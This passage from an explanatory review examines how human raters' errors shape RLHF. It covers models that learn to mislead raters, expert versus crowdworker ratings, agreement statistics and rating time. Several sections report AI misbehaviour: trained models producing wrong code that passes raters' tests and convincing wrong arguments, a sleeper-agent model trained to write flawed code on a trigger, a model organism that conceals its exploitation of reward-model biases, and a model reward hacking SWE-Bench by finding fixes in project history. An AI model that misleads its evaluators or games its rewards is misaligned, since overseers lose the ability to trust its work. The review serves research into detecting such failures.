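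The trained model's arguments were also more consistent. The original model's arguments sometimes began by supporting one answer and ended by supporting the other, which revealed the mistake. After training, the arguments usually supported the same answer throughout, and the flaw was more likely to be a subtle confusion about what caused what.

In programming, wrong code from the trained model often passed all three to five tests that a rater wrote, while wrong code from the original model typically failed the first test. In one case, the trained model's program passed all of the rater's tests but only 26.8% of the full set. The original model's program passed 58.3% of the full set, yet the rater rejected it. The trained model's wrong programs also had fewer functions and more tangled logic, so raters gave up reading them and relied on tests. They also contained fewer of the mistakes that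 raters looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

Wen and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to predict and exploit raters' tests. A simpler explanation is that training rewarded programs that handled easy inputs. Raters under time pressure also try easy inputs, so these programs would usually pass their tests even if the model hadn't learned to predict them.

### The control trained on true correctness

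Wen and colleagues repeated the training with a reward for correct answers and had raters judge the results on 160 of the original 250 questions. Correctness rose, which shows the training method could work. Approval rose only slightly or fell, and the false positive rate rose far less than with the imperfect rewards.

The programming half of this control is more informative. Raters became more confident in their verdicts on programs, and their confidence matched the truth better. In the reading task, the reward depended only on the final choice, so nothing improved the explanations. They were generally unconvincing, and many raters answered that they were unsure. Those raters were not misled because the arguments were poor, which is weak evidence that the answers were good. Rewarding a correct final choice does not by itself produce an explanation that helps a reader check it.

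### What "unintended" means here

Wen and colleagues call the effect unintended because they used none of the special prompts, data or rewards that earlier experiments used to induce deception. By contrast, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) deliberately trained a model to exploit known biases in reward models and to conceal that it does so. They released it with *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* so that other researchers could practice detecting such behavior.

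Wen and colleagues also tried a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input and predicts whether its answer is bad. Anthropic researchers had used a similar probe on a "sleeper agent", a model that many of them had earlier trained to write flawed code when a trigger appeared in the request. That probe scored 99.3% on a scale where guessing scores 50%. Wen and colleagues' probe did little better than guessing on their trained model, even when they used a more flexible version and tried many settings.

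This is good evidence that a detector built for planted deception can miss errors that arise in ordinary training, but it is weak evidence about intent. If the model had no internal sign that its program was wrong, which is possible under blind selection, the probe had nothing to detect. The model might also have represented the error in a form that this probe couldn't detect. The trigger switches the sleeper agent into a distinct state, which probably makes it unusually easy to detect. Detecting the errors wouldn't have proved intent either, because a probe can detect that a model is unsure of its answer even when the model has no plan to deceive the rater.

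Wen and colleagues did not compare raters with different abilities, which would have been more informative, and they list this among their limitations. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), which cites the failed probe, covers only what models do, and its authors decline to describe a model as seeking reward or wanting a high score.

### A challenge to the experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the original code and found serious problems with the reading task. During training, the reward models received the question, the two options and the model's argument, but not the passage, so they could not check the argument against the text. The model being trained received only the beginning of the passage, cut at 482 tokens. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o assess the shortened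 passages, and it judged that 86% to 88% of them did not contain enough information to identify the right answer.

In terms of the worked example, a was close to zero, so the model could only guess at the right answer, but training could still make its arguments more convincing. Chandna and colleagues' own run of the original code with the general reward behaved this way, with reward rising while accuracy slipped. The trained model gave the same letter (A or B) about 98% of the time.

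They then supplied the full passage to both models, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and asked for reasoning before the answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to guessing, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. So most of the gain in accuracy came from the full passage, while the decline may have disappeared because of the newer model or the changed prompts.

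The original authors told them that the limited information was part of the design, since real raters often can't check long documents either. That is true of many raters, but the paper had presented its training as standard and hadn't mentioned the cuts. A developer who noticed that the reward model was missing the passage would fix the problem.

Raters did accept the trained models' errors more often, and Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat those measurements. Their challenge instead undermines the inference that ordinary RLHF would have produced the errors, at least in the reading task. The programming result holds up better. The code cut about a third of the puzzle descriptions and limited answers to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense programs, but nobody has retrained that model without those limits.

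Other evidence supports the original claim. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that after RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses received the top satisfaction score, a 48% increase. Misleading language also became more common, including empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers, unverified claims and statements that are literally true but create a false impression. These increased by about 4% to 10% on a test of political neutrality. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and that this has happened in products trained on users' feedback, but they doubt that the 2024 experiment shows how strong the effect is when paid raters are the judges.

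### Answers that a program can check

One way to avoid raters' mistakes is to reward only what software can check, as developers now often do for mathematics and code. In the worked example, a reliable checker might have a = 2 and b = 0. Accuracy would rise to 99%, and the remaining errors would be half plain and half confident, as at the start.

No developer has published figures on how much this has reduced the need for raters. A checker can completely replace the rater's verdict on the final answer to a mathematics problem, but it doesn't check whether the explanation is sound or clear, as the control in the reading task showed. Medical advice, summaries and policy questions usually have no answer key, so their rewards still come from raters, reward models that imitate raters, or AI judges, which can have stronger biases than people.

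A checker also has to be thorough. In Wen and colleagues' programming experiment, both the main reward and the control reward were automatic. The main reward ran only two easy tests, so it reproduced the raters' weakness. The control reward ran all the tests, and the model trained on it misled people much less.

Even a thorough set of tests can have a loophole. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, reports that the files for SWE-Bench, a widely used collection of real software bugs for models to fix, still contained later versions of each project, including the solution. A model in training could earn the reward by searching the project's history for the fix, and in an experiment with the flawed files, a model did so increasingly often. After the developers removed the later versions from their own training files, they checked repeatedly and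 found no such behavior.

Errors can also spread when the check has no flaws. Soubki and colleagues trained a very small model, with half a billion parameters, on multiple-choice arithmetic and rewarded only correct answers. Each question came with a hint, such as "Another person suggested D." They varied how often the hints were right and trained three models at each rate. When hints were right 10% or 25% of the time, which is no better than guessing among four options, the models did not learn to follow them. When hints were right 50% of the time, one of the three models followed almost every wrong hint in a later test. At both 75% and 90%, two of the three did. A model trained without hints learned to answer 99% of the questions correctly.

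The checker in this experiment never rewarded a wrong answer. Following the hint was an easier way to get the right answer most of the time, and training reinforced it along with the correct answers it produced.

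## Raters with domain expertise

A rater who knows the subject can judge an answer by its content as well as its tone. Someone who remembers that a day on Jupiter lasts under ten hours can reject the two confident, well-written paragraphs about Mercury. An astronomer who has forgotten the figure may still notice that the answer relies on how fast Mercury orbits the Sun, which determines the length of its year, not its day. Recalling the right answer and spotting faulty reasoning both raise sensitivity, the rater's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

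Style also affects a rater's judgment less when the rater knows the subject. Suppose raters start out thinking that an answer is equally likely to be right or wrong, and a confident tone adds one point of log-odds in its favor. For a rater with no other evidence, the tone raises the estimated probability that the answer is right from 50% to 73%. If an expert remembers something about the subject that subtracts three points, the expert's estimate would be 5% for a plain answer and 12% for a confident one. The same tone moves the expert's estimate by 7 percentage points instead of 23.

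The unchanged one point matters for training. As in the earlier worked example, experts who notice more errors but like a confident tone as much as other raters do would make a model more accurate without making its remaining errors easier to notice. To make those errors easier to notice, the experts would also have to give less credit for tone, and showing that they do would take separate evidence.

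Expertise helps only if the error lies within the expert's field, the expert looks for it, and the question has a settled answer. Shortfalls at each step compound. Suppose that 80% of a model's errors fall within the expert's field, and that the expert examines half of the claims and recognizes 90% of the errors among them. The expert then catches 36% of all errors. If the expert approves 60% of the rest because of their style, the false positive rate is 38%. An expert with the same knowledge who examined 90% of the claims would catch 65% of the errors, for a false positive rate of 21%. These rates can't be calculated for questions without a settled answer, because experts disagree about what counts as an error.

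### Crowdworkers and professional translators

Research on machine translation has directly compared experts with crowdworkers, people hired online for small tasks. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) used news translations from a 2020 competition, covering 1,418 segments translated from English into German and 2,000 from Chinese into English. For each language pair, they chose ten complete sets of translations, some by machines and some by people.

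Crowdworkers and six professional translators scored the same segments from 0 to 6. Six other professionals marked individual errors, and their marks served as the standard. Major errors usually counted for five points and minor errors for one. The table shows average scores for four of the ten German translations.

| Translation into German | Crowdworkers (0 to 6) | Professionals (0 to 6) | Error points per segment |
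| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best human translation | 5.31 | 5.16 | 0.75 |
| Reworded human translation | 5.04 | 4.32 | 1.41 |
| Best machine translation | 5.11 | 3.95 | 2.02 |
| Worst machine translation | 4.85 | 3.32 | 2.99 |

The professionals' scores for the best and worst translations differed by 1.84 points, while the crowdworkers' differed by 0.46. The two groups nearly agreed on the best translation, but the crowdworkers scored the worst one 1.53 points higher than the professionals did. Leniency alone can't explain this, because it would have raised all the crowdworkers' scores by about the same amount.

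The crowdworkers' scores still contained some information. For German, their ranking of the ten translations correlated at 0.90 with the ranking by error points (calculated from the published averages). For Chinese, the correlation was only 0.32. There, their top choice was a machine translation that the professionals ranked seventh, and they ranked the professionals' second choice, a human translation, seventh. The professionals' rankings matched the ranking by error points almost perfectly in both languages.

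The best evidence here about style is the reworded translation, an existing human translation that linguists had rephrased as freely as they could. The professionals preferred it to every machine translation, while the crowdworkers ranked two machine translations above it. Freitag and colleagues think this supports the view that crowdworkers favor literal translations, which are easy to rate. If they are right, the professionals relied less on this surface feature than the crowdworkers did. But this is one set of translations, and literalness is a different trait from length or a confident tone.

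A job title that suggested expertise wasn't enough to make someone a reliable rater. In the competition's own ratings for German, a mix of researchers and translators ranked the reworded translation last of the ten. They used a different scale and rated only some of the documents, which may partly explain the result.

*A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) describes a study by Castilho and colleagues with similar results. In all 11 languages studied, crowdworkers gave machine translations higher scores than professionals did and corrected very little. Castilho and colleagues suggested that untrained people miss subtle differences and tend to accept translations that are hard to fix.

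These comparisons have two weaknesses. First, crowdworkers may differ from professionals in care as well as knowledge, and someone who clicks "5" without reading would produce the same narrow range of scores as someone who reads closely but can't see the errors. Second, the standard comes from other professional translators, not from errors planted in the text, so the comparisons wouldn't reveal a blind spot that the whole profession shares.

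The professionals agreed less about single segments than about averages. One group's scores for individual segments had a rank correlation of only about 0.5 with the errors marked by the other group. Among those marking errors in the Chinese translations, the strictest assigned 79% more points than the most lenient. RLHF uses ratings of single answers, and one translator's rating of one answer is much less reliable than these rankings of whole systems suggest.

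The machine translations are from 2020, and today's are much better, which probably makes expertise more valuable. Freitag and colleagues point out that inexperienced raters can give a useful signal while translations are poor, but that rater noise and bias may obscure this signal as quality improves.

### Claimed expertise and demonstrated skill

The quickest way for a developer to find experts is to filter a hiring platform by what people say about themselves. Hartmann (2026) tested how well this works in *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*. He asked 73 people to read 48 Reddit comments each and decide whether "they" meant a group, a specific person, or nobody in particular, as in "anyone who forgets their keys". Guessing would be right about a third of the time.

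The question had settled answers. Hartmann left out comments that were truly ambiguous, and he and another linguist agreed closely when they classified the rest independently, scoring 0.83 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Group | People | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Crowdworkers claiming skills in "English language" | 41 | 68.5% |
| Other crowdworkers | 25 | 69.0% |
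| Local students with good results in linguistics | 7 | 80.8% |

Claiming expertise made no difference. Hartmann thinks the platform's category was too vague for people to recognize that it meant linguistics. A language teacher or a copywriter could honestly tick "English language" without ever having studied pronouns, so the category may have named a different field from the one the errors were in.

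The local students did better even though English was their second language and the crowdworkers were native speakers. With only seven students, this could be luck. If the groups were equally good, a gap at least this large would turn up about one time in ten. Two of the students had also taken a course on gender and sexuality in English, which is close to the topic of the test. The result is therefore weaker evidence about linguistics students in general, but it fits the idea that narrow, relevant knowledge is what matters.

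Hartmann also tried choosing people by performance. He took the students and the crowdworkers who claimed expertise, dropped those who did badly on comments that required looking up the surrounding discussion, and kept the more accurate half of the rest. The 20 people who remained, 18 of them crowdworkers, averaged 78.5% accuracy. This figure overstates their accuracy, because he chose them partly on the same results he reported. A fair test would choose them on one set of comments and score them on another. Still, a short test with known answers would at least measure the skill a developer needs, which self-described expertise evidently didn't.

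The study also found that Kimi K3, an AI model with access to web search, outscored all but one of the 73 people. The model scored 94.5%, and the one person who did better, a local student, scored 95.7%. A majority vote of the 48 students and self-described experts reached 86.2%.

Suppose a crowdworker who is right 69% of the time rates a model that is right 94.5% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. When only one of them is right, it is the model about 88% of the time. Raising the rater's accuracy to the students' 80.8% only lowers this to about 80%. A rater who marks down every answer they disagree with would therefore mostly penalize correct answers. Raters can do better by rechecking those answers, and a good explanation from the model may change their minds. But as models improve, a credential that was once sufficient for rating them may no longer be.

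### Whether experts look for the error

Even the most qualified expert can overlook an error. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) built a system that answers questions about scientific papers. They asked scientists to judge its answers about papers they had written, a subject few people could know better.

One answer described how engineers had tested an array of microphones before putting it into service. An AI developer who reviewed it noted that it lacked detail and left out crucial information. A scientist also noticed that something was missing, but could name the skipped test and saw that the answer had the tests in the wrong order, which the developer had missed. A rater without that knowledge might have lowered the score slightly for lack of detail, while the scientist had a reason to call the answer wrong.

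Three scientists and their collaborators drew up a list of 20 kinds of error from 68 questions and answers. Ten other scientists then judged answers about their own papers. Without prompting, they noticed incorrect or incomplete statements. The list appeared to help them find problems they had overlooked, particularly subtle fabrications and faulty citations. The size of the benefit is unclear because looking at an answer again might have helped even without a list, and the study doesn't provide a false positive rate.

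Experts probably miss faulty citations because knowing a subject helps them judge whether a claim is plausible, and an invented reference with a sensible title and a well-known author looks plausible. Detecting it usually requires looking it up, which takes time rather than knowledge. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, trained programmers who ran only a few simple tests similarly failed to catch faulty code.

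Training could make these habits matter more. If experts reliably catch false claims but rarely open a citation, rewards based on their ratings will make false claims rarer but do little to reduce false citations. A developer who measured only the claims' accuracy would see steady progress. Selection through ratings is enough to produce this pattern, without any strategy by the model, as long as the model occasionally makes both kinds of error.

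### When experts disagree

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three certified psychiatrists barely agreed when they rated AI models' answers to messages about mental health. They scored 360 answers from 1 to 5 on eight qualities. The messages were invented and included some about suicide, psychosis and addiction. Before starting, the psychiatrists spent 90 minutes together going over the scales and discussing practice examples.

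The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the answers:

ICC = variation between answers / (variation between answers + variation between raters + everything else)

The ICC is 1 when all raters give each answer the same score, so that scores vary only between answers, and near 0 when a score has almost nothing to do with the answer. By a common convention, an ICC below 0.40 is poor and one of 0.75 or more is excellent.

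| Quality | ICC, one psychiatrist | ICC, average of three |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 0.366 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 |
| All eight qualities together | 0.269 | 0.525 |

Of the eight criteria, agreement was lowest for boundaries and highest for active listening. Even for correctness, which the instructions defined as conformity with clinical evidence, only a fifth of the variation in a single psychiatrist's scores came from differences between the answers.

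Much of the disagreement was systematic. On boundaries, two psychiatrists consistently applied clear but different standards. One gave 92% of the answers a 2, and explained in an interview that a high score required the AI to remind users explicitly that it was an AI and not a professional. The other was satisfied if the answer didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. The stricter psychiatrist gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 answers that the other gave a 4.

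The ICC treats such differences in strictness as disagreement, which exaggerates the problem for some kinds of training. Suppose one rater scores three answers 2, 3 and 4, and another scores them 3, 4 and 5. They rank the answers identically and would agree on every pairwise comparison, but the ICC is only 0.67. But strictness can't explain all the disagreement here. The most lenient psychiatrist scored an answer higher than the strictest one did in 52% of cases and lower in 15%, and a constant difference in strictness would never produce those lower scores.

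A low ICC can also mean that the answers were too similar. *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025) reports an ICC of 0.03 for counseling experts who judged how well an AI counselor softened a client's resistance to change. The clients, also simulated by AI, showed hardly any resistance, so the experts had little to judge. The psychiatrists' harm ratings may have had a similar problem, since one psychiatrist averaged more than 4.7 out of 5 on both harm scales.

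Averaging the ratings of more experts raises the ICC. If a single rater has a given ICC, the average of *k* raters has an ICC of *k* × ICC / (1 + (*k* − 1) × ICC), which gives the 0.525 in the table for three psychiatrists. By the same formula, it would take nine psychiatrists to reach 0.75 overall and 32 to reach it for boundaries. In the counseling study, single experts had ICCs of 0.20 to 0.26 on the other four scales, and averaging across the panel raised these to 0.79 to 0.84.

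A high ICC for an average means only that another panel of the same kind would probably produce similar averages, not that the average is right. Jafari and colleagues object to averaging for this reason. Their psychiatrists had different priorities: one looked first for anything that could hurt the user, another asked whether the person would go on to seek help, and the third put cultural context first. The average of their scores may describe a response that none of them would have recommended.

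Jafari and colleagues argue that better measurement can't resolve this disagreement, but that is too strong a conclusion to draw from three people. *VERA-MH* (2026), a safety test for mental health chatbots, reports chance-corrected agreement of 0.77 among practicing clinicians, after its developers narrowed the questions and arranged them as a sequence of steps. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the conversations and the measure of agreement were different. Still, clinicians can evidently agree on some safety questions if they are specific enough. However, it is easier to agree on how to apply a set of rules than to agree that the rules are right.

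Experts also find it hard to write down their standards. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tried to make a language model imitate nine experts who had scored business proposals for qualities such as innovativeness and market size. For seven of the nine, the model's predictions were less accurate when it was given the expert's professional background and stated criteria than when it was given the background alone. The researchers' technique for modifying the model may have caused this, and the experts may have been rationalizing, since they described their criteria only after scoring. If the stated criteria were incomplete, developers can't fully replace expert ratings with the experts' own instructions.

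As a rough comparison with ordinary raters, *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) notes that an influential early study of RLHF reported 72% to 77% agreement among its contractors, without correcting for chance. Two people who choose between two answers at random agree half the time, so the corrected figures are about 0.44 to 0.54. The tasks were too different to conclude that psychiatrists agree less than contractors, but hiring experts doesn't guarantee high agreement.

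### Do experts care less about style?

Experts can also like polished answers. Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?*, had three AI models answer 90 questions that people had posted on a public website and licensed therapists had already answered. They then asked 150 members of the public and 23 other licensed therapists to rate both sets of answers, without mentioning that some came from AI. Nearly half of the therapists who rated answers had more than ten years of experience.

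Both groups rated the AI answers as clearer, more encouraging and more respectful. The AI answers were also longer and used a richer vocabulary. Neither group was especially good at guessing which answers came from AI, so the therapists probably weren't just rating answers higher or lower because they recognized the source.

The AI answers may have been better. Therapists who reply on a message board may write quickly, and a longer reply can cover more of someone's problem. The researchers asked about clarity and warmth, which matter in an answer to a distressed person, and they had checked that none of the answers contained harmful content. The study therefore shows that professional training doesn't stop people from preferring longer, warmer text to their colleagues' answers, but it can't show that therapists overlook errors in polished answers.

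MultiPref, the collection in which raters chose the longer answer about 73% of the time, could provide a more direct test. Two crowdworkers and two experts judged each of its 10,461 comparisons, and none of the 227 raters was in both groups.

Ferrara and colleagues report the preference for length only for all raters combined, who chose the longer answer 73% of the time. The experts are still unlikely to have been indifferent to length. If each group made about half of the judgments and the experts chose the longer answer 50% of the time, the crowdworkers would have had to choose it 96% of the time. The experts could still have had a weaker preference than the crowdworkers, since rates of 65% for the experts and 81% for the crowdworkers would also average 73%.

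Both groups judged the same pairs, so anyone with the public data could calculate whether the experts favor longer answers more or less than the crowdworkers do. The comparison wouldn't show how much of either group's preference is justified, because MultiPref has no answer key. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) finds that raters disagreed about which answer was better in about 39% of MultiPref's pairs, even after setting aside those where nobody had more than a slight preference. That figure combines disagreements between experts and crowdworkers with disagreements within each group.

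The evidence that experts judge accuracy better is therefore fairly good for translation, where professionals distinguished good work from bad far more clearly than crowdworkers did. For style, the only evidence is the single reworded translation and the therapists' ratings, which conflict. A simple experiment could separate the two effects. Experts and non-experts would rate a right and a wrong answer to each question, with each answer written in a plain and a polished version. The difference in ratings between right and wrong answers would measure how much each group rewards correctness, and the difference between polished and plain versions would measure how much it rewards style. Hosking and colleagues came close by varying the tone of AI answers, but they served as the experts themselves.

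## More time per answer

Raters rely on style partly because checking takes time. Looking up how long a day on Mercury lasts takes perhaps a minute, so an answer with ten such claims takes about ten minutes to check. A rater with one minute can check only one of them.

Extra time helps only if the rater uses it to get better evidence. Psychologists often model a choice as a running total. Small, partly random pieces of evidence arrive for one answer or the other, and when time is up, the person chooses the answer that the total favors. The chance of choosing the right answer is then

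accuracy = Φ(v × √t)

Here t is the time in minutes, and v is how strongly the evidence points toward the right answer, relative to its randomness. Φ converts a position on the bell curve into a share, the reverse of the function z used earlier. If v is 0.5, accuracy rises from 69% after one minute to 84% after four and 94% after ten. But a rater who keeps rereading a persuasive wrong answer may collect evidence that points toward it, which makes v negative. If v is −0.5, accuracy falls from 31% to 16% and then 6% over the same times. Opening a source, redoing a calculation or running the code can change v, while rereading may only make the rater more confident in their first impression.

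### How long raters take

Several recent studies recorded how long ratings take. *PersonaJudge* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) timed 32 professional raters as they compared replies in short conversations, excluding pauses of more than 30 seconds. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) timed 51 lawyers who compared pieces of AI-written legal work or scored them one at a time against a rubric, which is a list of criteria. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), raters compared long answers about a document. In a fuller version of the task, they also marked the passages they liked or disliked and gave reasons. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) reports times for seven people who compared short stories on six qualities.

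| Study | Task | Time per judgment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| He and colleagues | Compare two chatbot replies | 56 to 57 seconds (mean) |
| Yang and colleagues | Compare two legal documents | 1.92 minutes (median) |
| Yang and colleagues | Score one legal document with a rubric | 4.73 minutes (median) |
| *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* | Compare two 450-word stories | 108 to 418 seconds (medians of the seven raters) |
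| CH-Wang and colleagues | Compare two long answers | 419 seconds (average) |
| CH-Wang and colleagues | Compare them and mark passages | 455 seconds (average) |

Two minutes is short for the legal documents. In half of the pairs, one document was about 600 or more words longer than the other. Most people read around 240 words a minute, so the extra words alone would take two and a half minutes. Each document appeared in two pairs, so the lawyers didn't have to start fresh every time, but they probably skimmed a lot.

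de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, observed skimming directly. They blurred the text of 1,000 pairs of answers so that 300 raters had to move the mouse over the words to read them. Raters often decided before they had finished reading. They rarely skipped words at the beginning of an answer but skipped more and more toward the end, especially in the answer they went on to reject. Training on such ratings would probably penalize an error in the last paragraph less than the same error in the first.

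### Are slower judgments more accurate?

The lawyers took more than twice as long with the rubric and did worse. For each task, Yang and colleagues had an AI model write documents at three levels of quality, by telling it how deep, precise and complete to be. When lawyers compared two documents directly, they preferred the one from the higher level 66.9% of the time. When they used the rubric, the higher-level document scored higher 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half. The two documents received the same number of points in about three-quarters of the comparisons on individual criteria. The lawyers spent the extra time applying criteria that mostly didn't distinguish the documents, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of giving raters more time for the same task.

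In the direct comparisons, lawyers preferred the higher-level document 70.8% of the time in the slower half of the data and 64.9% in the faster half. But the higher-level document was also longer in 99.3% of pairs, so a rater could have scored almost perfectly by always choosing the longer one. The higher rate in the slower half may reflect more careful judgment or just a stronger preference for longer documents.

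To separate quality from length, Yang and colleagues replaced the worse document in some pairs with a new version that was longer than the better one. Twelve of the lawyers judged 300 of these altered pairs and preferred the better document 43.7% of the time, down from 70.3% in the original pairs. Some of this drop may be justified, because the longer versions may have contained more useful analysis. It still suggests that practicing lawyers, at their usual pace, rely heavily on length or on something that comes with it. The study doesn't show whether ten minutes per comparison would have changed that.

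Raters may also take longer because a comparison is difficult. de Langis and colleagues found that raters who disagreed with each other had read more slowly than raters who agreed (338 milliseconds per word versus 315). Rereading an answer was more common among raters who agreed, but switching back and forth between the two answers was more common among those who disagreed. In CH-Wang and colleagues' study, raters spent seven minutes on each pair but reached only moderate agreement (0.47 after correcting for chance).

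A separate line of research uses response times to measure how strongly people prefer an answer. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) argues that the time someone takes to choose adds information to the choice itself, so a model can learn preferences from fewer comparisons. In the data *ResponseRank* (2025) examined, however, response time was only a weak signal of preference strength. Even a strong signal wouldn't show that the rater was right, since someone can quickly choose a confident wrong answer. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) points out that standard rating datasets don't record response times, so researchers can't check whether the hurried ratings were worse.

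For easy comparisons, more time may add little. Ye and colleagues told raters to spend 30 seconds to a minute comparing two answers to everyday instructions. Models trained on these ratings behaved much like models given reliable comparisons in the researchers' simulations, which suggests that people could judge these answers reasonably well in a hurry. No group had more time, so the study can't show whether more time would have improved the ratings.

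None of these studies randomly assigned different time limits to raters who judged the same answers, and none measured whether more time weakens the preference for long or confident answers. The experiment suggested earlier for comparing experts with non-experts could test the effect of more time, including its effect on this preference, if it also gave each rater a random time limit.

### Timed and untimed readers

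The clearest contrast between hurried and unhurried readers comes from *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021). Writers produced four-option multiple-choice questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens. Five people then read each question, had 40 seconds to skim or search the passage, and had another 5 seconds to answer. Three or five others read the whole passage with no time limit.

A question counted as hard if most of the timed readers got it wrong. Questions stayed in the collection only if a majority of people agreed on the answer and a majority of untimed readers called the question clear and answerable. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) later described the hard questions as ones that every untimed reader answered correctly, which is stricter than the original majority rule. Half of the final 6,737 questions were hard. When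 three new people read the passages without a time limit, their majority answer was right on 89.1% of hard questions and 97.0% of the others.

The researchers chose the hard questions because timed readers had failed on them, so the gap between timed and untimed readers on those questions is not a good measure of the typical benefit of time. Suppose every question were equally difficult and each timed reader had a 50% chance of getting it right. On about half of the questions, most of the five timed readers would be wrong by chance. Their accuracy on those "hard" questions would be about 31%, but five new timed readers would average 50% on the same questions.

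The bonuses Pang and colleagues paid allow a rough estimate without this selection. Timed readers earned $0.20 per correct answer and averaged $1.03 for ten questions, which implies they got about half right. Untimed readers earned $0.50 each time they agreed with the majority on both the answer and whether the question was clear. They averaged $8.13 for 20 questions, or about 16 bonuses. More time therefore seems to have raised accuracy from about 50% to at least 80%, although the pay also differed and one in every ten timed questions was an attention check.

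This is a large benefit, but the conditions were favorable because the passage contained the answer and readers needed no specialist knowledge to find it. The untimed readers read each passage only once for its 20 questions, so they needed 50 to 60 minutes in total, or about three minutes per question. Developers could save time in the same way by having one rater judge many answers about the same document. But several minutes may not be enough when flaws are harder to find. Wen and colleagues' programming raters had ten minutes per program and still approved nearly half of the trained model's incorrect programs.

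### A few minutes per exam question

Experts in a hurry can also miss errors. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) presents a collection of very difficult questions for testing AI models. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that FutureHouse, a research organization, audited the chemistry and biology questions and found that about 29% of the official answers were incorrect or misleading according to the published literature. Expert reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy fully. Scale AI, one of the organizations behind the collection, later ran its own check and put the error rate at 18%.

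The short reviews probably weren't the only cause. The organizers kept only questions that leading AI models got wrong. If a question's official answer is wrong, a model that answers correctly is marked wrong, and the question passes the filter. Suppose 5% of submitted questions have wrong official answers and all of them pass, along with 20% of the rest. Wrong official answers then make up 21% of what the reviewers see. Reviewers would have only a few minutes to catch errors that the filter had already concentrated, much as training concentrates the errors that raters miss.

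### Pay, effort and fatigue

Raters also need a reason to use the time. de Langis and colleagues paid $3 for a tutorial and ten comparisons, or at most $0.30 per comparison. Not counting time spent on the tutorial, a rater who spends one minute on each comparison earns $18 an hour, while one who spends ten minutes earns $1.80. A developer who wants careful checking therefore has to pay by the hour or pay more for answers that take longer to check.

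Hourly pay alone may not get raters to spend enough time on each answer. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, judges paid by the hour used other people's arguments and quotations to answer questions about a story they couldn't read, and they decided when to stop. Each extra round lowered their leaderboard score by about as much as giving the correct answer a probability of 80% instead of 83%. In a third of the debates they judged wrongly, they had stopped after a single round or right after changing their minds.

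Bonuses for accuracy can help, but only if the developer knows which ratings are accurate. Pang and colleagues rewarded untimed readers for agreeing with the majority, which worked because the majority was nearly always right. If most raters prefer confident answers, the same bonus would reward that preference. Bonuses based on questions with known answers avoid this problem. de Langis and colleagues also suggest asking raters about the later parts of each answer, which would give them a reason to read to the end.

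Longer tasks may tire raters and cancel some of the benefit, but there is little evidence on how much. He and colleagues asked their raters to explain each judgment while watching a replay of it, which took another 4.6 to 5.1 minutes. They found the work demanding and let people stop after every ten items, but did not formally measure fatigue. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?*, one fast rater, a professional reader, kept a steady pace through 60 pairs of stories. Removing their ratings changed the overall result about as much as removing a much slower rater's, so speed alone does not prove carelessness.

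### Many quick ratings or fewer slow ones

With 1,000 hours of rater time, a developer can collect 60,000 one-minute ratings or 6,000 ten-minute ratings. Suppose the developer spreads them over 3,000 pairs of answers, so that each pair gets 20 quick ratings or 2 slow ones. In every pair, the right answer deserves to score one point higher than the wrong one. Random error has a standard deviation of 4 points in a quick rating and 2 points in a slow one. In the second row below, raters also give the wrong answer extra points for sounding confident, 2 points in a quick rating and half a point in a slow one.

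| How often the average favors the right answer | 20 quick ratings | 2 slow ratings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Noise only | 87% | 76% |
| Noise and shared bias | 13% | 64% |

When the errors are purely random, the quick ratings give a more accurate result for the same rater time. A ten-minute rating takes as long as ten one-minute ratings, and averaging those ten divides the random error by √10, or about 3.2. A slow rating has to reduce the error by more than that to be worth the extra time, and here it only halves it.

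When raters share a bias, the result reverses. With ten times as many hours, the slow ratings would favor the right answer 87% of the time, while the quick ones would almost never do so. The slow ratings do better because the extra time reduced the bias to less than the one-point lead that the right answer deserves. If the ten minutes did not reduce raters' bias toward the confident answer, the developer would get fewer ratings with the same bias. The reasoning also applies when a developer collects one rating for each of many pairs, because the reward model then averages the ratings by learning patterns across pairs.

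The legal comparisons contain an example of each case. Individual lawyers chose the better document only two-thirds of the time, but when Yang and colleagues pooled the lawyers' choices, the resulting rankings of the three quality levels had an average correlation of 0.908 with the intended order. When the researchers made the worse document longer, 56.3% of choices favored it, so collecting more choices would not have helped.

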